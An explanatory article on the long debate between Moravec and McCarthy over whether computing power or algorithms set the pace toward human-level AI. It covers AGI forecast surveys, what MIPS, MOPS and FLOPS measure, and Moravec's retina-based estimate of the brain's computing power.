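# Computing power and algorithms in forecasts of human-level AI, and what MIPS and MOPS measure

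## Two views of what sets the pace of AI

Human-level artificial intelligence means, roughly, a machine that can do whatever a person can do with their mind. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend on what the forecaster thinks limits progress. Some think the main constraint is computing power, and they work out the date from the falling price of calculation. Others think the constraint is knowledge of how to program such a machine, in which case faster chips may barely move the date. They have disagreed for about fifty years, and the answer determines whether anyone can forecast a date at all, because hardware follows fairly smooth trends and ideas do not.

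Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that while working on robot vision in the early 1970s, he decided his laboratory's mainframe was "hugely insufficient" even for real-time vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory.

### Algorithms, operations and training

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow. An operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Two algorithms can do the same job with very different numbers of operations. For example, a program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names from the top down will make about half a million comparisons, on average, to find a name. A program that looks in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats will make about twenty. Getting the same gain from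 hardware alone would require a computer about 25,000 times faster.

Compute usually means the amount of calculation that a system has available or uses, counted in operations. It can be given as a rate, in operations per second, which describes a machine, or as a total number of operations, which describes a job. A computer that performs a billion operations a second performs 86.4 trillion in a day. A computer a tenth as fast takes ten days to do the same job and, if it has enough memory, reaches the same answer. The delay may not matter for a mathematical proof, but it does for a robot crossing a road.

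McCarthy used this difference to argue against his student, Hans Moravec. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he calculated from Moravec's own estimates that their computer should need 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, to process a single million-pixel picture fully. A newer model would take about nine hours. So if speed were the only thing missing, somebody should be able to show the method working slowly. A defender of Moravec can reply that developing a vision program takes trial and error, which is impractical when each picture takes two days.

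Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The computer runs the network on an example, measures the error, adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Running the finished network, called inference, does not change the numbers. Developers pay for training before anyone uses the system and for inference each time someone uses it.

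Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, pointed out that animals must each learn individually, whereas a manufacturer could train a program on a supercomputer with perhaps 1,000 times the power of anything that fits in a robot, then copy the result into any number of robots with modest processors. The question "How much compute does human-level AI need?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of compute. Training compute, the total used to produce a model, can be huge while inference compute, the operations used to run it, stays manageable. Laboratories also use R and D compute for experiments to find better methods.

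### The inputs to progress

A 2019 forum post, *On AI and Compute*, offers a simple formula: Capability = Compute × Algorithms. The formula is crude, since capability and algorithm quality have no natural units, but it helps separate the factors that contribute to progress.

A project's compute depends on hardware prices and the project's budget, which can change at very different rates. An OpenAI analysis discussed in the post found that the compute used in the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Ryan Carey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, pointed out that the compute a dollar could buy was growing about 4 to 12 times more slowly. Most of the growth came from bigger budgets, and Carey thought even the richest companies could keep up that pace for only about another two and a half years. Growth continued after that, though more slowly.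 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of fourfold to fivefold growth a year, compared with nearly elevenfold for a 3.5-month doubling.

The other factor in the formula is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when a system can reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters often combine it with hardware by multiplying actual compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date, and they call the product effective compute. A laboratory that halves the operations it needs doubles its effective compute on the same hardware. A rise in effective compute therefore doesn't by itself support the hardware view, because it includes gains from better algorithms.

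The last two items on the list are data and researchers. Data are the examples a network learns from or, in older systems, the facts programmers typed in. Researchers find the algorithms, and the money that pays them could also buy hardware.

Moravec modeled that competition in 1998, in an exchange that appears with Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. The model assumes that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation runs 100 million instructions a second in year 1, that human-level performance takes a million times that, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with a workstation each cost $200 million a year and reach that level in year 20, because a millionfold gain takes about twenty halvings. If there are instead only ten researchers, each with a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware is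 good enough in year 14.

Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Robin Hanson, later known as an economist, answered that the model lacked its most important part, a function giving the rate of successful trials for any mix of computers and people. He added that if extra researchers never slowed each other down, the sensible plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap.

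### Weak and strong forms of each view

The compute-centred view, that growth in available compute mainly determines when human-level AI arrives, has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that a machine needs some minimum number of operations to match a person, however good its program. Moravec (1976) made at least this claim in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* when he called computing power an "essential ingredient" that most plans for AI left out.

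The strong form also predicts that researchers will find the algorithms soon after enough operations become cheap. Moravec believed this too. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote in the same essay, arguing that cheap computing lets people test methods that were previously too slow to try. Two decades later, Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance tends to improve at the rate that researchers get faster machines.

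The weak form of the algorithm-centred view is that hardware alone will not be sufficient. In 1976, McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. The strong form is that the hardware already suffices and only ideas are lacking. McCarthy held this view too, and he still held it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), where he wrote that in his opinion the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them."

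The weak forms of the two views are compatible, because human-level AI could require a minimum number of operations even if reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee it. The strong forms conflict. If the computers of the late 1970s were fast enough, then by 2007 adequate hardware had existed for three decades without producing human-level AI, and the algorithms clearly do not follow soon after the hardware. But if the minimum is where Moravec put it in 1998, at a level he expected cheap machines to reach in the 2020s, those three decades are not evidence against him.

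Both men qualified their strongest claims. McCarthy granted that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence" might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec granted that if a few researchers suddenly received a vast amount of computing power, other bottlenecks would appear. He called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" only under the circumstances of the time.

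### Requirement, explanation and prediction

People in this debate often use evidence about one of three questions to answer another. The first is what human-level AI requires, meaning the fewest operations that the best possible program would need. The second is how much each input contributed to past progress. The third is which trends best predict when human-level AI will arrive, and a trend can be a useful predictor without being a cause.

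McCarthy thought existing machines were powerful enough for human-level AI, but he conceded that the quickest way to achieve it might involve much faster ones. Someone who shares his view of what AI requires could therefore use hardware to guess when it will arrive, without inconsistency.

History is also an uncertain guide to requirements. Moravec's evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they looked so dependent on processing speed. Those researchers chose problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and if they were right, there was no particular reason for progress on those problems to track computer speed. Moravec answered that they had underestimated how much unconscious processing underlies human thought. He also said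 that this processing takes "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed, which concedes part of Hanson's point.

A good explanation of the past does not automatically give an optimistic forecast either. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, read OpenAI's trend as bad news. What AI could do by 2018 was already known, so if getting that far had taken an enormous increase in compute, he reasoned, the algorithms must be worse than people had assumed. He also thought the increase could not go on at the same rate. *On AI and Compute* describes an initial reaction that was the opposite, that AI must be more capable than it looked. In terms of the formula, both views accepted the same new figure for compute, but Garfinkel's lowered the estimate of algorithms while the other raised the estimate of capability. The post concludes that Garfinkel's choice is probably the better default.

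A factor can also be strictly necessary and still predict nothing if everyone has more than enough of it. Suppose fifty schools enter a written mathematics competition in which no pupil can score a point without a pencil. If every pupil brings ten pencils and uses one, ranking the schools by pencils per pupil predicts the results no better than chance. If a shortage leaves some schools with one pencil for every twenty pupils, the same ranking becomes an excellent way to predict which schools will lose, although pencils are no more necessary than before.

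If McCarthy was right, AI researchers have had more than enough computing power since the 1970s, and a further doubling of computer speed is little help in predicting when the ideas needed for human-level AI will come. Moravec's view implies that computing power was too scarce for decades, so hardware trends gave the earliest possible date for human-level AI. On the strong form of his view, it would arrive soon after that date.

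Forecasters can measure compute, whereas McCarthy had no comparable quantity to extrapolate. In slides from a talk, McCarthy (2004) put the wait for human-level AI at "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." *On AI and Compute* concentrates on compute "partly because it's the easiest to measure", according to its author's reply to a reader. Ease of measurement is a fair reason to include compute in a forecast, but it is not evidence that compute is the scarce input.

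### What forecasters have meant by "human-level"

McCarthy described the goal as programs that "solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans." Most people will understand that description, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a forecast has come true. Pollsters have long tried to define the goal more precisely. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces such surveys back to 1972, when most of the people Michie polled at a London lecture series thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years off.

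Later surveys defined human-level AI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that required machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some about machines that could do every task and others about machines that could do every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered only work that is mainly non-physical, but compared AI with very good professionals. The panel included superforecasters, who are people with strong records of accurate prediction. The institute and the forecasting website Metaculus use the now common term artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

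| Forecast | What counts | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus in early 2026, from Sarma and colleagues | The website's own test for AGI, easier than many definitions | About 2033 |
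| *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. They are dates by which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists.

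Grace and colleagues collected two estimates, one for machines that can do every task and one for machines that can do every job. The estimates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, since jobs are made of tasks. The wording may not account for all of this gap. The people who answered about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But the form of a question clearly has a large effect on the answers. The even-odds date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away when the researchers named probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities.

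Some forecasters are also predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it has measurable effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

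Cost matters especially for forecasts based on hardware. The conditions "more cheaply than human workers" and "no more than five times the cost" both include the price of running a system in what is being forecast. In Moravec's 1998 model, suitable hardware is available in year 14 to anyone who can spend $10 million a year, and in year 20 on an ordinary workstation. The difference in budget moves the date by six years, even with the same assumptions about brains, algorithms and the price trend.

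In some senses of the term, AGI has already arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

One can also define the threshold by inputs, such as training compute. Sarma and colleagues accept this as a rough aid to policy, because officials may find inputs easier to observe than abilities, but they warn that a given level of input does not determine what a system can do. This approach would be useless for the dispute between Moravec and McCarthy, because it makes the compute-centred view true by definition.

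## What MIPS, MOPS and FLOPS count

Moravec rated computers and brains in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single command that a processor is built to carry out, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch the number stored at this address". Programmers usually write in a programming language, and a program called a compiler translates their text into instructions for a particular kind of processor.

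### MIPS and running time

The MIPS figure for a program comes from the number of instructions the processor executed and the time it took:

MIPS = instruction count ÷ (running time in seconds × 1,000,000)

An equivalent formula uses the processor's clock. Each tick of the clock is a cycle, and the running time is the instruction count, multiplied by the average number of cycles per instruction, divided by the clock rate. Put that into the first formula and the instruction count cancels out:

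MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 1,000,000)

The cancellation is a problem for predicting how long a job will take, because that depends on how many instructions the job needs. Coherence's *Measuring Performance* (1995), a set of teaching slides, gives an example in which the faster version of a program gets the lower score. Two compilers translate the program for a 100 MHz processor, which runs 100 million cycles a second. Version A has 5 million instructions that take one cycle each, 1 million that take two and 1 million that take three. Version B is the same except that it has 10 million one-cycle instructions.

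| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 7 million | 12 million |
| Cycles | 10 million | 15 million |
| Cycles per instruction | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| Running time | 0.10 s | 0.15 s |
| MIPS | 70 | 80 |

Version B has a higher MIPS rating but takes 50% longer to run. Its 5 million extra instructions are all quick, so they raise the average number of instructions executed per second while adding nothing to the result.

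Cycles per instruction is an average, so it also depends on which instructions a program uses. In 1959 Jack Gibson of IBM tried to define a standard mixture of instructions, based mainly on seven scientific programs. Moving data to and from memory made up 31.2% of the mixture, and dividing whole numbers made up only 0.2%. A program with a lot of division would run well below the rate Gibson's mixture implied.

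### How the VAX became 1 MIPS

Comparing different kinds of processor is harder still, because their instructions do different amounts of work. On the VAX-11/780, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) released in 1977, one instruction could fetch two numbers from memory, add them and store the sum. The simpler "reduced instruction set" (RISC) processors that became popular in the 1980s needed four instructions for this: two to fetch the numbers, one to add them and one to store the sum. If both machines take the same time, the RISC machine has four times the MIPS.

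VAX instructions also varied a great deal. Emer and Clark attached a hardware counter to working machines for *A Characterization of Processor Performance in the VAX-11/780* (1984). They found that simple instructions, such as moves, basic arithmetic and jumps, made up about 84% of those executed, but some of the rare complicated ones took a large share of the processing time.

DEC marketed the VAX-11/780 as equal to an IBM System/370 running a million instructions a second. The VAX executed about 500,000 of its own instructions a second, or one every ten cycles. Its "1 MIPS" rating therefore described its speed relative to an IBM machine, and other manufacturers soon began using the VAX as a reference in the same way. A "5 MIPS" computer ran programs about five times as fast as a VAX, however many instructions it executed a second.

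MIPS ratings were only a rough guide to speed, and by the mid-1980s engineers were joking that the unit's name stood for "Meaningless Indicator of Processor Speed". MIPS (1987), a computer company that shared its name with the unit, explained in a performance brief that by "5-mips" it meant four to six times the speed of a VAX on programs that use whole numbers. It also cited measurements of a DEC machine rated at 6 that ran between three and seven times as fast as the original VAX. In the company's own results, a Sun-4/260 with a published rating of 10 was slower than the company's M/800, rated 8, on eight of nine tests. This comparison is not neutral, because the company was selling the M/800 and pieced together one of the Sun's scores from fragmentary data.

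### From counting instructions to timing programs

The obvious solution was to give every computer the same program and time it. Dhrystone, a small test program from 1984 that works on whole numbers and text, was a popular choice. The VAX ran Dhrystone's main loop 1,757 times a second, and that speed became one "Dhrystone MIPS".

Dhrystone also had problems. The company MIPS got 15,100 loops a second from its M/1000 computer with the compiler's optimisation turned off, and 23,700 with most of it turned on. The brief also lists a Cray X-MP supercomputer at 18,530, slightly behind a Sun-4 workstation at 19,000. The Cray was designed for scientific arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which Dhrystone doesn't include. The company recommended against comparing machines on Dhrystone alone, even though its own did very well on it.

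The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) replaced the single small test with a set of larger programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. This helped, but manufacturers could still inflate individual results. Coherence describes a SPEC test that multiplied grids of numbers and spent 99% of its time on a single line of the program. When a compiler rearranged that line's work to avoid slow memory accesses, an IBM workstation's score rose enormously with no change to the hardware.

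Moravec took his figures for recent computers from benchmarks like these. In the exchange with Hanson and others, he counted one point on SPEC's 1992 scale as 1 MIPS, one point on its 1995 scale as 40 MIPS, and one point on a Macintosh benchmark as 0.66 MIPS. The first conversion is natural, since the 1992 scale set the VAX at 1. So when he wrote that AI programs had 500 MIPS available by 1998, he meant something like the speed of 500 VAXes, not a measured count of 500 million instructions a second.

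He defended the method by saying that the benchmarks test calculation and memory fairly and usually agree "within a factor better than two". If that's right, the choice of benchmark hardly affects his forecasts. He thought computer performance was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, so a rating that is wrong by a factor of two would move a predicted date by one year.

### Operations, MOPS and FLOPS

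MOPS usually stands for millions of operations per second. *Lecture 3, Performance* (Squire, 2017) lists it next to MIPS, with separate units for operations on whole numbers and on floating-point numbers. MOPS can also stand for memory operations per second, which measures how often a computer reads or writes its memory. A computer that makes 200 million memory reads a second does 200 MOPS in the first sense and 200 million MOPS in the second.

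Even in the first sense, a MOPS figure is uninformative without the kind of operation and its width, meaning the number of binary digits (bits) in the numbers it works on. Suppose a processor can do 64 million additions or multiplications a second on 8-bit numbers. To add two 64-bit numbers, it has to split each into eight pieces and add them piece by piece, as people do with columns of digits, so it can do at most 8 million such additions a second. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers by the ordinary method takes 64 small multiplications, plus some additions to combine the results, so it can do fewer than 1 million of these a second. The same processor could correctly be rated at 64 MOPS for 8-bit operations or less than 1 MOPS for 64-bit multiplication.

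In 1974 the computer scientist David Kuck raised a similar difficulty with counting instructions. A single instruction might do trivial bookkeeping on one machine and multiply two lists of numbers on another, so he thought it made more sense to count operations. For numerical work he suggested counting only floating-point operations, because the rest were largely overhead.

Computers store floating-point numbers in a form of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³. This lets them handle very large and very small numbers. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. People write "FLOPS" for both the total and the rate, which can cause confusion. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s about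 317 years. Ten thousand of these machines, working together perfectly, would need less than 12 days.

Floating-point operations also vary in difficulty. Coherence suggests weighting them, with an addition counting as 1, a multiplication as 2, a division as 4 and a function such as a sine as 8. The slides also note that a compiler would have a FLOP/s rating near zero on any machine, even a fast one, because compilers do almost no floating-point arithmetic.

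### Precision and peak rates

The number of bits matters as much for FLOP/s as for MOPS. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 16-bit one about three. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks mostly work well with shorter ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so designers can fit more circuits on a chip.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used in large numbers since 2022, has special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Nvidia rates these circuits at 67 trillion FLOP/s for 64-bit numbers, 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. It also advertises 3,958 trillion for 8-bit networks in which two of every four stored values are zero, a figure that includes the multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The highest rating is 59 times the lowest. TOP500, the best-known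 ranking of supercomputers, uses 64-bit arithmetic, so comparing a machine on that list with an AI data centre rated in 8-bit operations would be badly misleading.

All of these are peak rates. A manufacturer calculates the peak by multiplying the clock rate by the most operations the chip can do in a cycle, which assumes that every circuit is always busy. *Measuring Performance* calls the equivalent figure for instructions, peak MIPS, "completely unrealistic". A textbook supplement called *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS* uses Intel's i860, announced in February 1989, as an example. The processor could do up to two floating-point operations and one whole-number operation per cycle, and Intel was aiming for a clock rate of 50 MHz. At that rate, its peak would be 100 million FLOP/s, or 150 MOPS if the whole-number operation is included. Intel used the peak performance to compare the chip with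 other computers before customers could run programs on it.

A sustained rate is one measured on a real program. In 2016 the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight reached 93 quadrillion FLOP/s on the TOP500 test, or 74% of its peak of 125 quadrillion. The test involves solving a huge set of linear equations, which suits supercomputers well, and many other programs reach a much smaller share of the peak. Multiplying the number of chips in a data centre by their peak rate and the length of a training run therefore gives an upper limit on the training compute, and the true figure can be far lower.

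### Memory

A fast processor is of little use if the program does not fit in memory. Moravec observed that the ratio of memory to speed had stayed about the same through the history of computing, at roughly one megabyte (a million bytes) per MIPS. He called this ratio a "time constant". It is roughly the time a computer needs to run once through everything in its memory, which is one second at one megabyte per MIPS.

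Moravec's example is the early Macintosh, which ran at half a MIPS. The original 1984 model had an eighth of a megabyte and seemed very fast, but it could only run small programs. With half a megabyte, it ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. With four megabytes, eight times what the rule would suggest, it was "intolerably slow". Moravec thought customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory.

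Moravec noted exceptions, such as video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have few. AI chips are an extreme case of the first kind. If each 16-bit operation counts as an instruction, an H100 should have almost 1,000 terabytes of memory under his rule. The standard version has 80 gigabytes, about 12,000 times less. The rule describes computers that people used interactively in the twentieth century, and it doesn't predict how much memory comes with a given number of operations today.

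Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, is a separate limit. The H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers, and its peak rate is 989 trillion operations a second. To reach that peak, a program has to do about 590 operations with each number it fetches. A language model that writes text for one user does only about two, a multiplication and an addition, with each stored number for every word or part of a word, so it runs at less than 1% of the peak rate. Companies raise this by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip can use each number many times after fetching it.

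Bandwidth also has peak and sustained rates. *Memory bandwidth* (2024) discusses a test called STREAM, which measures the sustained rate as a computer reads and writes very large lists of numbers. The computer reaches its peak rate only when the data is already in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor.

### Communication between processors

Large computers consist of many processors, which have to exchange data. Moravec learned how much this can slow them down during a 1992 sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine. The CM-2 model he used had 4,096 tiny processors connected in a grid. It was very good at problems in which each processor mainly needs data from its neighbours.

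Moravec's program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map. The readings and the map were on separate grids, and repeatedly aligning them meant sending data all over the machine. He tried half a dozen ways of arranging the work and never got more than about 40 MIPS. The ordinary Sun workstation on his desk did 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done as well, for much less money and trouble.

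He told this story in reply to Hanson, who had suggested that AI researchers with Connection Machines had more computing power before 1990 than Moravec said. The story is about one programmer whose program suited the machine badly, but Moravec says other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories "got very little use". The nominal speed of a laboratory's hardware can therefore be a poor guide to the computing power available to its researchers.

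Communication tends to become a bigger problem as computers get more processors. Giving every pair of processors a direct link takes 45 links for 10 processors and 4,950 for 100. Engineers use fewer links, but then messages have to share them or pass through several processors.

Traversed edges per second (TEPS) is an attempt to measure this directly. A graph here is a set of points, some of which are connected by lines called edges. The Graph 500 benchmark has a computer build a huge random graph and pick 64 starting points. From each, the computer visits all the points one edge away, then all those two edges away, and so on until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of edges it follows per second. This involves hardly any arithmetic, and because the graph is random, the next point could be anywhere in memory, so the score depends mainly on how fast the machine moves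 data.

*Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives the record in November 2014 as about 23 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS), held by the American supercomputer Sequoia. The group uses TEPS to compare computers with brains, on the theory that a signal passing between two neurons is like a step along an edge in a graph. TEPS measures how fast a computer communicates internally and FLOP/s measures how fast it does arithmetic, so a high score on one is not evidence of a high score on the other.

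### Similar programs on similar machines

Special-purpose hardware makes a single speed rating even harder to interpret. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second with the help of custom chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS. He rated it at 1,000 MIPS for anything other than chess. Both ratings are reasonable, but the first estimates how powerful an ordinary computer would have to be to play chess as fast.

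Comparisons over long periods run into the same difficulty, because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) linked a series of measures, starting with the time early machines took to add two numbers, then instructions or operations per second, then benchmarks such as Dhrystone and SPEC. He concluded that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times as fast as a person calculating by hand, depending on the standard used. The upper figure is about 45 times the lower one, but this gap is small compared with the growth in speed.

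The choice of unit can also change the apparent trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found that since the 1940s, the MIPS a dollar could buy had grown tenfold about every five years, while the FLOP/s a dollar could buy had grown tenfold about every 7.7 years. In 50 years, the first rate gives a 10-billion-fold improvement and the second about a 3-million-fold improvement. Some of the difference may come from which machines each dataset includes, but extrapolating the two trends will give very different dates for human-level AI.

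Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's paper in 1998 alongside Hanson, gave an assessment of MIPS that still seems right. He thought it probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it was informative about very different systems. He accepted it anyway, for lack of anything better. He thought errors from the unit would matter less because estimates in this field were likely to be good only to the nearest factor of ten.

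A tenfold error matters more when computing gets cheaper more slowly. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec assumed in his model, the error moves a forecast by a little over three years. AI Impacts found a much slower rate over the last six to eight years of its data, with tenfold growth taking 10 to 16 years, which would move the forecast by the same 10 to 16 years.

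## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Forecasters who use hardware growth to predict when human-level AI will arrive need to know how much computing power it requires, and most have based their estimates on the brain. The brain has no instruction set or clock rate, so researchers have to estimate its computing power indirectly. Some count its parts and signals. Others take a part of the brain whose function a computer can already perform and scale up the computing power that function requires. Moravec's best-known estimate scales up from the retina.

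### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, contains about 100 million neurons, but only about a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain. Each fibre carries signals mainly about edges and movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec therefore treated the retina's output as a million edge or motion detections about ten times a second.

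Robot vision programs also detect edges and motion, and they needed about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

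Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, without simulating each neuron.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power three times. He recalled in 2004 that he had first compared the number of switching events in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations a second, which he wrote up in 1974. For his book *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated the retina's computing power and scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. *Natural Language Processing* (1996), a conference paper that borrows his numbers, uses the same figure, given as 10 million MIPS. For *Robot* (1998),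 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

The retina figure was a billion operations a second in both books, so the tenfold increase came entirely from scaling by a different quantity. Neither quantity gives a firm number. By the counts in Moravec's 1998 paper, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make the total 10¹² operations a second. A total of 10¹³ requires a ratio of 10,000. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) allows for both ratios, because the ratio depends on whether one counts the retina's light-sensitive cells.

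The volume ratio is no more reliable, because estimates of the retina's weight differ widely. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith also cites an estimate of 0.4 grams. If the heavier figure is right, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and scaling by volume gives 4 × 10¹², less than Moravec's 1988 figure. Scaling by the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, would give 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

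### Is the retina typical?

Anders Sandberg raised this question in the 1998 commentary that also contains the exchange with Hanson. He pointed out that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform in structure. It also has to be flat, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing.

Sandberg preferred to scale by neuron count. He said that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and mistakenly concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be 10 to 100 times too small. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so by Sandberg's numbers Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too large.

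Moravec's reply did not mention the mistake. He argued that volume was a better guide because evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same amount of materials and energy. He therefore expected brains to do as much computing as possible per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

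He agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another part of the brain if he knew of a convincing computer equivalent. He also couldn't tell whether his estimate for the brain was too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, the retina may have evolved to do an unusual amount of computing for its size, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so it may have evolved better designs, which would make the estimate too low.

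The 1,000 MIPS for the retina may be too low. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and Moravec left these functions out of his calculation. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the exact pulses of retinal cells. Versions covering the whole retina would need roughly 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 or 100,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

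Carlsmith gave these high figures little weight because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and because predicting every pulse may be much harder than getting the same useful information out of an image. He noted that an efficient image classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten pictures a second. That is ten times what Moravec allowed for the retina, but the classifier recognises whole objects.

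### The Deep Blue comparison

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. He had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and it was close to Kasparov in strength. Because chess is a strange task for a human brain, he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at only 1/30 efficiency when playing it. He concluded that the two players' similar strength supported the retina calculation.

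This is very weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The 1/30 is Deep Blue's rating divided by Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec's earlier estimate of 10¹³ would have given an efficiency of about 1/3, and an estimate of 10¹⁶ would have given about 1/3,000. Moravec could have explained either figure just as easily.

Other tasks give very different efficiencies. Moravec (1998), in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, put a person's ability at general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. For a 100-million-MIPS brain, that is an efficiency of less than one part in 100 trillion. The 1996 conference paper attributes to him a figure of 10,000 MIPS even for grandmaster-level chess, a thousandth of his estimate for the brain at the time.

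The comparison makes an estimate of the brain's computing power far below 3 million MIPS look a little odd, because it implies that a computer could imitate all of Kasparov, including his chess, with less power than Deep Blue used for chess alone. But that would be possible if Deep Blue's way of playing was inefficient.

### Counting spikes

Sandberg proposed counting spikes, the electrical pulses neurons use to communicate. He grouped the roughly 30 billion neurons of the cortex into columns of about 100, making around 10⁸ columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. With 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions a second, or 100 times Moravec's figure.

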